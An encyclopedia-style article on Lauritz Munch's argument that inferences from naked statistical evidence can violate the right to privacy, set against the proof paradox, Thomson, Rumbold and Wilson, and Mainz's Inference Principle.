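# Lauritz Munch on privacy rights and inferences from naked statistical evidence

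## Statistical proof and the right to privacy before 2021

Lauritz Aastrup Munch is a Danish philosopher who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the morality of privacy, *Don't Look* (2021), at Aarhus University. In "Privacy rights and 'naked' statistical evidence", published in *Philosophical Studies* the same year, Munch argues that a person's right to privacy can limit what others may infer about them from statistics. On this view, predicting what someone keeps in a safe may be morally no better than X-raying the safe, provided the two methods make the conclusion about equally probable. The argument draws on two separate debates, one about proof in court and one about what the right to privacy protects.

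### The proof paradox

Suppose a bus damages Smith's car. The marks show that a bus did it, but nothing shows whose bus it was. Smith sues the Blue Bus Company, which runs 80 percent of the buses in the city; Red Bus runs the rest. In a civil case like this, the claimant must prove the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers often interpret as a probability above 0.5. Blue Bus's share of the buses seems to meet that standard, but most people who consider the case judge that a court should not hold the company liable on this figure alone.

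Suppose instead that Smith has no figures but has an eyewitness, who says the bus belonged to Blue Bus and is right about such things 80 percent of the time. Most people would be comfortable with a jury finding against the company. Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, compares the two cases and traces the puzzle to a real suit, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1945. The trial judge kept the case from the jury because the evidence was insufficient, and the higher court agreed. In experiments, large majorities of mock jurors also refuse to find a company liable based on its share of the traffic.

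Philosophers call this the proof paradox. The 80 percent figure is naked statistical evidence, meaning evidence that consists only of how common a trait is in some group, with nothing that traces back to the particular event. The testimony is individualized evidence, because it is connected to the particular bus. What makes the comparison awkward is that the two have roughly the same probative value, that is, they make the conclusion about equally probable. (Strictly, the witness's word yields a probability of 0.8 only if the court starts from even odds between the companies. A court that had both the testimony and the traffic figures could put the probability at about 0.94.)

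Few would object if Smith had the eyewitness and added the company's share of the buses as corroboration, so the resistance is not to statistics as such. DNA evidence is a harder case, since a laboratory can only estimate how likely a chance match is. *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* (Ross 2020) describes an assault case in which the only evidence is a DNA match with a one in ten million chance of error. Adams thinks that courts now generally accept cases built on DNA alone, but Ross finds no legal consensus about them.

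Some writers would give up the resistance altogether. Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics alone should suffice for a verdict, because discounting accurate evidence makes trials less accurate, which harms victims. Krauss also cites the American judge Richard Posner, who held that all evidence is probabilistic and that statistical evidence merely makes the probability explicit. This view has some merit, since calling a witness 80 percent reliable already means placing the testimony in a class of similar testimonies and counting the errors. Anyone who wants to defend the ordinary judgment about Blue Bus therefore has to identify something other than a higher probability that the witness provides and the traffic figure does not.

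### What the statistics lack

The reasoning from the traffic figure to the company has a standard form, the statistical syllogism, which Munch sets out like this:

> Most Fs are Gs.
> a is F.
> So a is probably a G.

If most buses in a city belong to Blue Bus, and a bus in that city hit Smith's car, then the bus probably belonged to Blue Bus. If all the city's buses belonged to Blue Bus, we could be certain that this one did, but "most" allows exceptions. The statistic is still useful, because anyone who has to guess the owner is more likely to be right with it than without it.

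Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, describe the weaker conclusion in terms of credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Outright belief, by contrast, is a commitment to something's being true. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets may have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose and yet not quite believe that it will, which is why they do not throw it away before the draw. Statistical evidence can therefore justify a high credence even where it does not justify belief. Ross adds that an individual can think "probably" and act on that, but a court has to treat the defendant either as liable or as not liable. Part of the problem with Blue Bus may therefore come from the court's need to give a verdict. This matters for privacy because a curious neighbour does not have to give one.

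Two diagnoses of what statistical evidence lacks have attracted most of the attention. One is that it lacks sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If a Red Bus had hit Smith's car, Blue Bus would still run 80 percent of the buses, so anyone relying on that figure would still conclude that Blue Bus did it. But the eyewitness would most likely have seen a red bus and said so. Enoch and Fisher (2015), in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, trace the suspicion of statistical evidence to this lack of sensitivity.

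Enoch and Fisher, together with the philosopher Levi Spectre, gave a practical reason for courts to care about it. If liability depends on market share, the law weakens its own incentives for a company to drive carefully, because the company's conduct on the day makes no difference to the evidence against it. Adams replies that this leaves out people's actual objection, that a finding on such evidence would *wrong* the defendant.

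The rival diagnosis appeals to safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. A belief based on the traffic figure could easily have been false, because one bus in five is a Red Bus and nothing strange would have had to happen for one of those to be on Smith's street that evening. For a witness to be wrong, something has to have interfered, such as bad light or a lapse of memory. This contrast requires "easily" to mean something other than "often", because by stipulation the witness is wrong just as often as beliefs based on the figure are. Defenders of safety accept this and measure how easily an error could have occurred by how little the world would have had to change for it to occur.

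Both diagnoses remain in dispute. In *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, Pardo (2026) argues that something like safety affects the value of legal evidence far more than sensitivity does. Pardo also denies that there is a paradox to solve, arguing that American courts compare the parties' explanations of what happened rather than checking whether a probability exceeds 0.5.

### Looking, listening and knowing

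Munch's article concerns a moral right to privacy, which people may have whatever the law says. Judith Jarvis Thomson began *The Right to Privacy* (1975) by remarking that nobody seemed to have a very clear idea what the right was. She questioned the familiar proposal that it is the right "to be let alone", observing that police who use an X-ray device to watch a man through the walls of his house could say they have let him alone, since they never went near him.

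Thomson held that what people call the right to privacy is a collection of other rights, chiefly over one's property and one's body. If a man owns a picture and keeps it in a safe, his ownership includes a right that others not look at it, and a stranger who X-rays the safe to see the picture violates that right. Her account needs no separate right to privacy to explain the wrong, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the sceptical accounts.

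Thomson also held that one can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but never "by simply knowing something about him". In her view, nobody has a right that a given fact about them remain unknown, and the wrong lies in how a person got the information. Two people may therefore know the same thing about a third when only one of them wronged him to find it out. Munch observes that many writers have assumed this view but few have discussed it at length. It seems to imply that inference does not violate the right to privacy, because someone who works out a fact need not have looked at anything they had no right to look at.

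A different approach starts from the interest theory of rights, which holds that people have a right when some interest of theirs is important enough to put others under a duty. In 2015, the philosopher Andrei Marmor argued that the right to privacy protects people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others, so that they can show different sides of themselves to different people. Marmor agreed with Thomson that a violation depends mostly on how someone obtains information, but denied that the right to privacy reduces to rights over property and the body. He required only reasonable control because people can't dictate how others see them, and the tax office is entitled to know about a beach house even if its owner objects.

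If an interest explains the right to privacy, we can ask whether any method of finding things out, including inference, damages that interest. Thomson's account is harder to apply to inference, because it is hard to say what property of mine another person uses by thinking.

### Annabel and Sherlock Holmes

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. Twitter users could have it scan the public tweets of everyone they followed and alert them to signs of distress. Nobody told the people whose tweets it scanned. The charity held that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Many users disagreed, and the charity permanently took the app down nine days after the launch.

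Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, trace the charity's reasoning back to Thomson's treatment of waiver, the act by which a right-holder permits what the right would otherwise forbid. Thomson held that the owner of a picture waives the right over it by inviting someone to look, making someone look, or not minding who looks. Thomson held that the owner also waives the right by leaving the picture where a visitor could hardly avoid seeing it, or where nobody could be expected to know that it belonged to anyone, even if the owner wants nobody to see it. Thomson did not discuss inference, but Rumbold and Wilson think that, by the same logic, whoever waives the right over the picture would also waive it over whatever a viewer can work out from the picture.

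Rumbold and Wilson reject the idea that anyone can waive a right by accident, because waiving a right is a deliberate act. Carelessness releases others only from the duties it makes impossible to carry out. If I leave my picture where you cannot help seeing it, you no longer have a duty not to see it, but you still have a duty not to describe it to others. Likewise, someone whose neighbours are having a loud and very personal argument cannot avoid hearing that they are arguing, but can avoid straining to catch the details. Rumbold and Wilson compare this with property rights. A man who gives his neighbour a key so that he can water the garden has not given him the use of the swimming pool.

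Rumbold and Wilson argue that a person may intentionally publish one piece of information without intending to publish a second piece that others can infer from it. Since waiving a right requires intention, the person keeps the right over the second piece. Their example is Annabel, a famous actress who wants to keep her rare genetic disorder private. To encourage people to donate their genetic code to research, she posts her own DNA online under her name, not realising that an expert could infer the disorder from it. Brian, a researcher, does so and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he has violated her right to privacy, whereas on Thomson's view, as they understand it, he has violated none of her rights. They answer the objection that Annabel was foolish and has only herself to blame by pointing out that a driver who leaves the keys in the car still owns the car.

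Brian, however, both works out the diagnosis and tells the press. A reader who feels that he has wronged Annabel may be reacting only to the publicity, in which case we can learn little about inference from the example.

In their next case, Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and deduces from her stories that she has the disorder, but tells nobody. Rumbold and Wilson accept that he "infringes (possibly even violates)" her right merely by making the effort to deduce it. By an infringement they mean an act that goes against a right but may still be justified overall, and by a violation they mean an infringement that is wrong all things considered. This is a large concession for the sake of a theory, and Mainz (2022) has since argued against it in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. The same reasoning seems to apply to anyone who infers from a colleague's new clothes and good mood that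 the colleague is in a new relationship, or who gathers from a few remarks over dinner that a sister has lost her job.

Rumbold and Wilson make their theory less demanding in three ways. First, some inferences are involuntary, and nobody has a duty to avoid what they cannot help. A guest who tastes a friend's bad coq au vin, for example, cannot help doubting the friend's story of a summer spent training as a chef. Second, an infringement may be justified, as when a family needs to know about the lost job in order to help. Third, and most importantly, the duty applies only where one has reason to think that the information was once private and that the person would want it kept so. Brian could have inferred Annabel's eye colour from her DNA and announced it without failing in any duty to her. This restriction brings the theory closer to ordinary judgment, but it makes the scope of the right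 depend on what others can reasonably be expected to guess about a person's wishes, which Rumbold and Wilson admit is a rough and vague test.

Rumbold and Wilson go on to apply their theory to statistical models that predict a Twitter user's voting habits or sexuality from public posts. Brian reads Annabel's own genome and Holmes listens to her own stories, but a model of this kind may rely on little more than what is common among people who post similar things. Munch objects that Rumbold and Wilson overlook this difference.

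## Munch's 2021 argument that statistical inference can violate privacy

### The briefcase

To test whether this difference matters, Munch compares two cases that are meant to differ only in the kind of evidence someone acquires. In *Individualized*, B uses an X-ray device to see what is in A's briefcase. The device is not perfectly reliable, and A could fool it with a jammer that feeds it a false image. In *Statistical*, B instead predicts the briefcase's contents from publicly available facts about A. The two methods have roughly the same probative value.

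Suppose A keeps a trade union card in the briefcase and would rather nobody knew. B knows A's job and workplace, and that 85 percent of people who do that job there carry such a card. B therefore has a credence of 0.85 that A has one. Someone who started from even odds would reach the same credence by using an X-ray device that is right 85 percent of the time.

If A had left the union, however, the device would probably have shown a briefcase without a card, because it shows a card with a probability of 0.85 if there is one and 0.15 if there is not. B's prediction would have stayed the same, because A would still have had the same job. The image is therefore normally sensitive to what is in the briefcase, allowing for the jammer, while the prediction is not. Munch grants that the contrast probably also depends on what explains the statistics. If B had relied partly on A's absence from work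 on the day of a strike, A's leaving the union might well have changed B's evidence and therefore the prediction.

Many people will feel that B wrongs A with the X-ray device but not with the prediction. This is the reverse of what happens in court. The weakness of the statistic in the Blue Bus case makes relying on it seem wrong and gives the company a complaint, whereas in *Statistical* the same weakness makes B's conduct seem harmless and gives A less to complain about. Munch finds this striking but doesn't think it should discourage the comparison. A court goes wrong by acting on poor evidence, but someone who violates privacy plausibly goes wrong by acquiring evidence, so we should expect people to mind less when the evidence is poor. The literature on legal proof can therefore help explain how the two kinds of evidence differ, but it can't settle whether B wrongs A.

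Munch considers some other reasons why *Statistical* might seem innocent. One is that people often can't help drawing inferences. But sometimes they can, and Munch suspects that many would find B's prediction permissible even if everyone had full control over their inferences. Another is that violating privacy requires the prospect of obtaining information. That doesn't distinguish the cases either, since B clearly learns something from the statistics.

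### What earlier defences left out

Several writers had already argued that inferences from data threaten privacy. Munch complains that they do not always make clear whether they think such inferences violate a right or merely warrant concern. They also do not address the epistemic difference between an X-ray image and a prediction, which a sceptic would obviously appeal to.

Rumbold and Wilson say that inferences can violate a right, but their argument about Annabel's genome relies on the view that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. Munch sees no clear problem with allowing that people sometimes can. Many philosophers hold that to consent is to communicate something to another person, and people sometimes communicate something other than what they intend. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, give the example of a speaker who tries to ask for a cup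 of coffee in a foreign language but mistakenly asks the listener to paint the speaker's car. On a communicative account, the speaker has consented to the painting.

This account has some appeal because listeners can hear words but can't inspect intentions. Munch and Mainz endorse the philosopher R. J. Bolinger's principle that people should be able, in principle, to find out the facts that shape their duties. Otherwise, people who try in good faith to respect a right bear an unfair share of the burden of mistakes. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz, who does not share Munch's conclusion about statistics, has since used the point about consent against Rumbold and Wilson.

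The criticism doesn't show that Annabel waived her right over the diagnosis, because that depends on what her post communicated. Someone could read a genome published for research as an open invitation to analyse it, or as an invitation to analyse it only for research. Munch shares Rumbold and Wilson's conclusion that inferences can violate the right to privacy, and regards the two arguments as largely complementary, but objects to how much theirs rests on intuitions about waiver. Rumbold and Wilson admit that their argument hardly depends on any particular theory of what privacy rights are for, so it offers little to someone who accepts that the X-ray wrongs A but doesn't see why a prediction would.

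### Testing inference against the values behind the right

Munch's own strategy is to begin with the reasons philosophers have given for thinking that violations of privacy are wrong. We then ask whether those reasons still apply when an act can at best justify the belief that something is very probable. If they do, anyone who condemns the X-ray for those reasons should be prepared to condemn some predictions too. (The philosopher Molly Powell has since made a related complaint about the wider debate. Powell (2025), in *Privacy*, suggests that philosophers rely too heavily on thought experiments and intuitions when they define the right.)

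Munch relies on a principle he calls Parity, that we ought to treat two cases similarly if they are equivalent in a number of morally relevant properties and do not differ in any others. He applies it to the briefcase example to reach what he calls the symmetry thesis, that there is not necessarily a morally relevant difference between directly accessing someone's private information and inferring the same content statistically, at least where the evidence has roughly similar probative value. Munch holds that the most influential accounts of why privacy violations are wrong support the thesis, either directly or with plausible further premises. Some accounts rely on such premises much more than others.

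In a 2020 article, Munch argued that the risk of later abuse explains why some violations of privacy are wrong. Munch suggests that we would have no reason to worry about our privacy around aliens who were hard-wired never to misuse what they learned about us.

This concern easily extends to statistical inference. Suppose that B is a manager who refuses to promote union members. A credence of 0.85 that A is a union member gives B a reason to pass A over, and the effect on A's career is the same whether that credence came from an X-ray or a table of figures. B can act on it without an outright belief, let alone one that is sensitive to the facts. Munch points to research on discrimination, which shows that people are often willing to treat others worse on the basis of even poor proxies, such as group membership.

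The step does need a premise about motives. In Munch's example, evidence that someone is gay gives a reason for harassment only to a person who already aims to harass gay people. A tolerant B might do nothing with the information, in which case there is no harm. But the same is true of a tolerant B with an X-ray device, so this is a limitation of the harm account rather than an objection to the symmetry. Munch notes that a worry about domination could replace the worry about likely harm. A would then have a complaint about being at B's mercy, however unlikely B is to do anything.

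People also have an interest in what others think of them. The philosopher David Owens holds that our lives go worse if friends, colleagues and others in our social space think badly of us, and that such an attitude can itself wrong us. If privacy protects us from such judgments, it matters whether statistical evidence can support them.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that naked statistical evidence can't support blame. Suppose a shopkeeper knows that nine out of ten of the teenagers who came in one afternoon stole something, and has no other evidence about any of them. The shopkeeper may be 90 percent confident that a given teenager is a thief, but resenting that teenager would seem out of place. Buchak thinks statistical evidence can justify this degree of confidence, or credence, but that credences, unlike beliefs, can't play the right role in holding one another responsible. If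 she is right, B's statistics don't put B in a position to blame A for anything, and the interest in not being judged would seem to count only against the X-ray.

One can answer that people will blame each other on statistical grounds whether or not they should, so A would need protection from B's mistake. As Munch acknowledges, this raises the question of whether moral rights are also meant to protect us from other people's mistakes, including reasonable ones. Cressida Gaukroger, who has written on privacy and "getting away with it", argues that the right to privacy does. Anyone who thinks privacy exists to shield us from judgments that others would be entitled to make will not be persuaded.

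The argument from judgment may be easier to defend if it doesn't rely on blame, which is only one way others can think badly of us. A colleague who is 85 percent sure that A drinks too much may refrain from blaming A but still become wary, condescending, or pitying. These attitudes don't obviously require outright belief, and A might mind them as much as blame. Even so, the argument from judgment needs more support than the argument from harm, because it depends either on what credences can justify or on a controversial claim about mistakes.

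A third group of accounts appeals to autonomy, people's right to run their own lives. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg counted "what personal information to disclose to others, what information to conceal" among the choices at the heart of autonomy. Munch sets aside the different suggestion that a loss of privacy damages people's capacity to choose, because nobody has plausibly shown that it does.

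If autonomy includes Feinberg's choice, the X-ray interferes with it, because A decided to conceal the card and B found out anyway. The prediction seems to interfere too, because A made the same decision and B ends up just as confident.

Whether this is enough depends on what A was entitled to decide. Having a say over whether one's briefcase stays closed is much narrower than having a say over every conclusion that others might draw from one's job. A defender of the symmetry needs at least part of the broader entitlement, and would have to say where it stops. The two cases also differ in sensitivity. If A left the union, B's prediction in *Statistical* would be false, whereas B could X-ray the briefcase again and find the card gone. One could argue that A's secret has therefore not got out in *Statistical*, and that B has only made a good guess. But if everyone had guessed a person's secret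 correctly, it would be little consolation to tell them that they could have made the guess wrong by living differently.

### Credal privacy

Philosophers have mostly discussed privacy in terms of what others know or believe. If Munch is right, we also have reason to care about credal privacy, or privacy against others having well-founded high credences about our private affairs. Munch knows of no one who had directly raised its importance before.

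Munch does not try to settle the possible objection that a violation requires at least the prospect of knowledge and that statistics can't provide it, partly because philosophers disagree so much about what knowledge is. Some, such as Sarah Moss, also hold that we can know that something is probable, and statistical evidence seems a good way of coming to know that. Requiring knowledge would therefore not clearly rule out B's prediction as a violation.

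A harder problem is that high credences can be misplaced. Many hold that people can lose privacy only with regard to truths, since believing a falsehood about someone is not finding something out. Munch asks us to imagine a gay man who, according to all the available evidence, is very probably not gay. If others learn of this probability, has he lost any privacy? One might say no, because the evidence is misleading, or yes, because it is a fact that he is very probably not gay, given the evidence, and others now know it. The same question arises for the 15 percent of A's colleagues who have no union card but whom B expects to have one.

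The question may be avoidable, because someone's privacy can be violated without being lost. In another of Munch's examples, someone secretly watches a person in the shower whose naked body they already know perfectly well, having seen it with permission. The watcher forms no new belief about what the body looks like, so no privacy is lost on an account that identifies a loss of privacy with a gain in justified belief. Yet the watching still seems to violate the person's privacy. If so, B might violate the right of a colleague who has no union card just by trying to find out whether they have one, as B would by using an X-ray device that malfunctioned.

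### Naked exposure

So far the comparison has covered only how good B's evidence is and what B might do with it. But being *seen* may itself be bad, whatever the viewer learns. The philosopher Thomas Nagel writes, "Naked exposure itself, whether or not it arouses disapproval, is disqualifying." He gives no argument for this and says little about what naked exposure is. In an appendix, Munch interprets naked exposure in terms of the quality of the viewer's experience and asks whether it gives us a reason to reject the symmetry thesis.

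Munch begins with two cases set in a bathroom. In *Bathroom 1*, B watches A through a hidden camera, though steam blurs the picture slightly. In *Bathroom 2*, B notes some mundane facts about A and uses a sophisticated algorithm to predict exactly what A is doing. B's evidence has a probative value of about 0.85 in both cases. Munch accepts, for the sake of argument, that only *Bathroom 1* involves naked exposure and that this makes a moral difference.

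The next pair of cases keeps the evidence the same. In *Newspaper 1*, a magazine prints a front-page photograph of Mr. Famous sitting on the toilet, without his consent. In *Newspaper 2*, a journalist who has the photograph describes it carefully in objective prose, and the magazine fills its front page with the description. Mr. Famous has reason to object to both, but the photograph seems worse. The difference lies in what Munch calls the mode of representation, here picture or text, since the evidence in both cases comes from the same photograph.

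Finally, Munch imagines an algorithm that receives the same mundane facts as in *Bathroom 2* but produces a video instead of a probability. It combines a large amount of video that B acquired permissibly into a fake that is virtually indistinguishable from a real recording of A in the bathroom. All the evidence about what A is doing is still statistical, but Munch finds it hard to believe that this would be less worrying than the hidden camera, if naked exposure is what worries us.

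Naked exposure can therefore vary while the kind of evidence stays the same, and it can occur when the evidence is purely statistical. This is enough for Munch to deny that naked exposure distinguishes the two kinds of evidence. The deepfake case gives weaker support to the claim that *predicting* what A is doing is wrong. Many people would object just as strongly to a realistic fake video that B had made without any evidence, so their reaction to the deepfake may have nothing to do with inference. Nagel's point could also still explain why spying on people is worse than making predictions about them in most ordinary cases, since cameras, unlike predictions, usually produce pictures.

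### How much the thesis commits us to

The symmetry thesis allows for this, because it is only the claim that there is *not necessarily* a moral difference. Someone who accepts it can hold that most X-rays are worse than most predictions, as long as the reason isn't the type of evidence. Because of the condition about probative value, the thesis also wouldn't require us to treat the two alike if B's statistics gave a credence of 0.3 and the X-ray gave 0.99.

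Munch also takes no position on which inferences violate the right to privacy. That depends on which account of the right is correct. For example, B's intentions are crucial if what matters is later harm, but hardly matter if the concern is A's choice about what to disclose. Munch adds that the argument is compatible with the view that social conventions help determine what counts as a violation, provided that some features of the acts themselves make those conventions reasonable.

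The argument is less clearly effective against someone who follows Thomson and explains privacy through property. On that view, B uses something of A's by looking inside the briefcase but not, it seems, by predicting what is in it. This would be a moral difference between the cases that doesn't depend on sensitivity or credence. Munch replies that some cases seem to be about privacy even though they arguably don't give us the sense that anyone has used what belongs to someone else. That would show that property can't explain everything about privacy, but a critic could still hold that it explains what is wrong with X-raying a briefcase.

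Munch admits that arguments from symmetry are rarely decisive, because someone may always come up with a relevant difference that nobody had considered. Munch also explicitly allows that a reader who is certain that B does nothing wrong in *Statistical* can take the argument as evidence against any account of privacy that implies otherwise. But the reader can't keep such an account, accept that it applies equally to both cases, and condemn only the X-ray.

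Munch's argument is about what moral agents in general may do, and Munch warns that it might need reworking before it is applied to states. It doesn't cover how legislators should regulate prediction. In the dissertation's conclusion, Munch goes somewhat further and suggests that there may be a compelling case for banning the use of predictive algorithms on private matters when there is no legitimate cause. When there is such a cause, Munch thinks prediction may sometimes be justified, in the same way as a police raid based on reasonable suspicion.

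## Replies and Munch's later account of the right, from 2022

### The neighbour's pickup truck

Jakob Mainz, who has also written with Munch, takes a very different view of inference in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, which appeared online in August 2022 and in a journal issue in 2024. Mainz defends what he calls the Inference Principle, that whoever obtained information legitimately may infer anything they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He uses "legitimately" to mean that the person did nothing morally wrong in obtaining the information, whether or not it is good evidence.

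Suppose Jones is proud of his pickup truck and often tells his neighbour Tim technical details about it. Tim, a data scientist, wants to find out how Jones is likely to vote. He trains a model on publicly available data and finds that people who own that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. The model puts the probability that Jones will do so at, say, 85 percent. Jones does always vote Republican, but he doesn't want Tim to know this and has no idea that it can be inferred from his truck. Mainz holds that Tim has not violated Jones's right to privacy.

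Tim is in almost the same position as B in Munch's *Statistical*, who is 85 percent confident that A carries a union card. Mainz also gives a case that involves no statistics. Smith, who is on dialysis, mentions this to Tom, a doctor, without realising that only people with dysfunctional kidneys need it, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are dysfunctional. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* treats the two cases alike, because Mainz thinks it makes no difference whether an inference is deductive. Hardly anyone would accuse Tom of violating Smith's privacy. Tim's case seems less clear, if only because Tim set out to discover something that Jones wanted to keep to himself.

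### Can legitimate steps add up to a violation?

Mainz's main argument is that they can't. Jones chose to tell Tim about the truck, Tim was free to use the public data, and then he only ran a calculation. If Tim did nothing wrong at any point, it is hard to see how a violation could have occurred. Mainz compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of property, according to which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point, however unequal it is. Just as we can't tell whether someone's wealth is unjust merely from how much they have, Mainz argues, we can't tell whether an inference was wrong merely from whether the person it concerns would mind.

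Critics of Nozick object that people did not acquire many of their actual possessions justly. Mainz grants that companies and governments have likewise obtained much of the personal information they hold illegitimately, and that the principle does not protect what they infer from it. Mainz also suggests an exception for deception. If Tom had asked Smith about his treatment because he knew what the answer would reveal and knew that Smith did not, Tom might have obtained the information illegitimately. This exception could be large, since it seems to cover anyone who invites people to share trivial facts in order to work out things they don't know they are revealing. It does not cover Tim, because Jones brought up the truck himself.

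The principle also covers people who have shared nothing. Suppose Facebook infers the politics of someone who has no account from what that person's friends have posted. Mainz denies that this violates the person's right to privacy, because we all make similar guesses about people whose friends are outspoken. If Facebook does something wrong, Mainz thinks, it may be in how it uses the inference, for example to manipulate voters, or in how it obtained the names of its users' friends. But the person without an account, unlike Jones, has not waived anything, so the principle has to rest on the innocence of the steps and not only on the idea that people give up their right when they share information.

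Mainz adds that if Tom violated Smith's right just by drawing a conclusion, then having a thought could violate someone's rights. Many philosophers reject this and would say that a racist thought violates nobody's rights, although acting on it may. Mainz agrees with them but doesn't want the principle to depend on this view, and points out that Tim's computer does the inferring in the Jones case. Even someone who thinks that thoughts can wrong people could therefore accept that Tim did nothing wrong. But the computer's role also makes the Jones case harder to defend, because asking a computer how Jones votes is an action, as pointing a device at a briefcase is, so Tim can't appeal to the freedom to think what we like.

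### What Tim would have to avoid

Rumbold and Wilson hold that people can keep their right to privacy over what others infer from information they have made public. Mainz argues that this view would place strange obligations on Tim. Suppose Tim knew about trucks and voting before Jones moved in, and knows he won't be able to stop himself from drawing the conclusion once he sees what Jones drives. Tim would then have an obligation to look away when Jones comes home, and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about his truck, even though Jones wants him to listen. Other considerations could perhaps outweigh these obligations. If Tim lacked the logical skill to make the inference, he would have a reason not to take an introductory logic course.

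Rumbold and Wilson say that nobody has a duty to avoid an inference they can't help making. Mainz replies that Tim can avoid this one by looking away in time. Rumbold and Wilson could also say that such a duty would demand too much of Tim. Mainz thinks this fits badly with the importance they attach to privacy, which they want to protect even from the inferences people make in their heads. Moreover, philosophers who object that a duty is too demanding usually mean that we may stop after doing enough, not that we have no duty to do anything.

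This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the inference itself wrongs Jones. It is less serious if the wrong is *trying* to find out, which Rumbold and Wilson emphasise in the case of Sherlock Holmes. Someone who shouldn't listen at a neighbour's door doesn't have to take precautions at home against overhearing the neighbour.

### Mainz on the symmetry thesis

Mainz discusses Munch's article on statistical evidence only briefly. In a footnote to *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz mentions the symmetry thesis as a possible source of objections and leaves a satisfying reply for another occasion. Mainz describes the thesis as the view that there are no good reasons to think the X-ray and the prediction differ with respect to privacy. This is stronger than Munch's own claim that they do not *necessarily* differ. Mainz then suggests that the Inference Principle plausibly explains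 why we often object to the X-ray but not to the prediction. Under that principle, if B obtained the facts about A's job legitimately, B may infer anything from them.

This short remark seems to be one of the few direct discussions of the 2021 article, and it fits most people's reactions to the two cases. Whether it justifies those reactions depends on whether the inference is itself a legitimate step. Nozick requires both that people start out with what is justly theirs and that each transfer be just. B might legitimately own an X-ray device and legitimately stand next to A's briefcase, and yet wrong A by switching the device on. So even if B has done nothing wrong so far, B's next step may not be legitimate. Mainz assumes what Munch disputes if he counts the inference among the legitimate steps, but if he leaves it out, the parallel with Nozick no longer supports the principle.

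Mainz could answer that an inference, unlike an X-ray, only draws out what B's information already contains. He cites the logicians' idea that information is "closed under entailment", and concludes that anyone who waives the right over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. But this argument fits the case of Smith's kidneys better than that of Jones's vote, because owning a truck does not entail voting Republican. At most, Tim's evidence entails that Jones is *probably* a Republican voter given that evidence, and Munch's question about credal privacy was whether people can have a claim against others working out such probabilities.

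In another footnote, Mainz acknowledges that on some theories of the right to privacy, a step may be illegitimate because of the consequences of someone having the information. They might misuse it, for example, or the person it concerns might lose control over how they present themselves. Munch relied on such theories to defend the symmetry thesis, and Mainz gives their supporters no reason to call B's prediction legitimate.

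The Inference Principle is more useful to someone who is already confident that B's prediction is innocent. Munch allows such a reader to reject any theory of privacy that implies otherwise, and they could adopt the principle instead. They would then need another explanation of what is wrong with the X-ray. Mainz leaves that explanation open and claims only that the principle is at least as plausible as its negation.

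### Duties about what to believe

If a prediction can violate the right to privacy, the violation might be B's looking up the figures, drawing a conclusion from them, or ending up with a degree of confidence about A. Munch considered the last possibility in "How Privacy Rights Engender Direct Doxastic Duties", a paper from the same year as the article on statistics. A doxastic duty is a duty about what to believe. It is indirect if it requires us to do something that keeps us from forming a belief, like looking away from Jones's driveway. A direct one applies to the belief itself, so someone who already has the evidence ought not to draw the conclusion.

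In the dissertation, Munch argues that the considerations behind the right to privacy sometimes give us a duty to suspend judgment about other people's private affairs. This contradicts Thomson's view that nobody violates a right to privacy simply by knowing something. Munch admits that the argument needs controversial premises from epistemology. For instance, if we can only have a duty to do what we are able to do, the argument requires that we have enough direct control over our beliefs to withhold them. Munch offers little defence of these premises, and accepts that a supporter of Thomson might treat the argument as a reason to reject one of them.

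Munch also considers the objection that "violation of privacy" may by definition refer only to ways of acquiring evidence. Munch replies that even then the argument would have identified a wrong, and would be mistaken only in calling it a violation of privacy.

It is not clear how much a duty to suspend judgment would help people like A, because suspending judgment is compatible with a high credence. B could fulfil the duty by not believing that A is a union member, yet remain 85 percent confident of it and refuse to promote A on that basis. To protect A, the duty would have to apply to credences as well. But that would mean asking B to be less confident than the evidence warrants, which seems harder to justify than asking B not to jump to conclusions.

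### Privacy violations as inquiry

Munch's later work puts the violation earlier. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, was collecting vast amounts of internet and mobile phone data. Nobody at the agency looked at most of the data. The philosopher Kevin Macnish argued in 2018 that the NSA therefore mostly did not violate people's right to privacy, although it may have wronged them in some other way. This seems to follow from the epistemic account of privacy, on which you have privacy about a fact with regard to another person if and only if that person does not know or rationally believe it.

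In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* (*Analysis*, 2024), Munch defends the epistemic account but resists Macnish's conclusion. Munch gives two cases in which someone seems to violate the right to privacy without learning anything. Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house but never watches the footage. Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about Linda. The alignment challenge, as Munch calls it, is to explain how someone can violate a person's right to privacy while leaving that person's privacy intact.

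His answer is the inquiry account, on which we can describe every act that violates the right to privacy as an inquiry. To inquire, a person must have an attitude, such as curiosity, directed at answering a question, and must take steps towards the answer. Someone who looks up at the sky only to stretch a stiff neck is not inquiring into the weather. Nor is someone who would like to know about the weather but does nothing to find out. Barrack gathers evidence about Dough, so he has begun an inquiry even though he never completes it. Shoshana also inquires, but her inquiry goes wrong. On this account, the right to privacy is a right against certain inquiries, and it is connected with privacy because people usually come to know things by inquiring.

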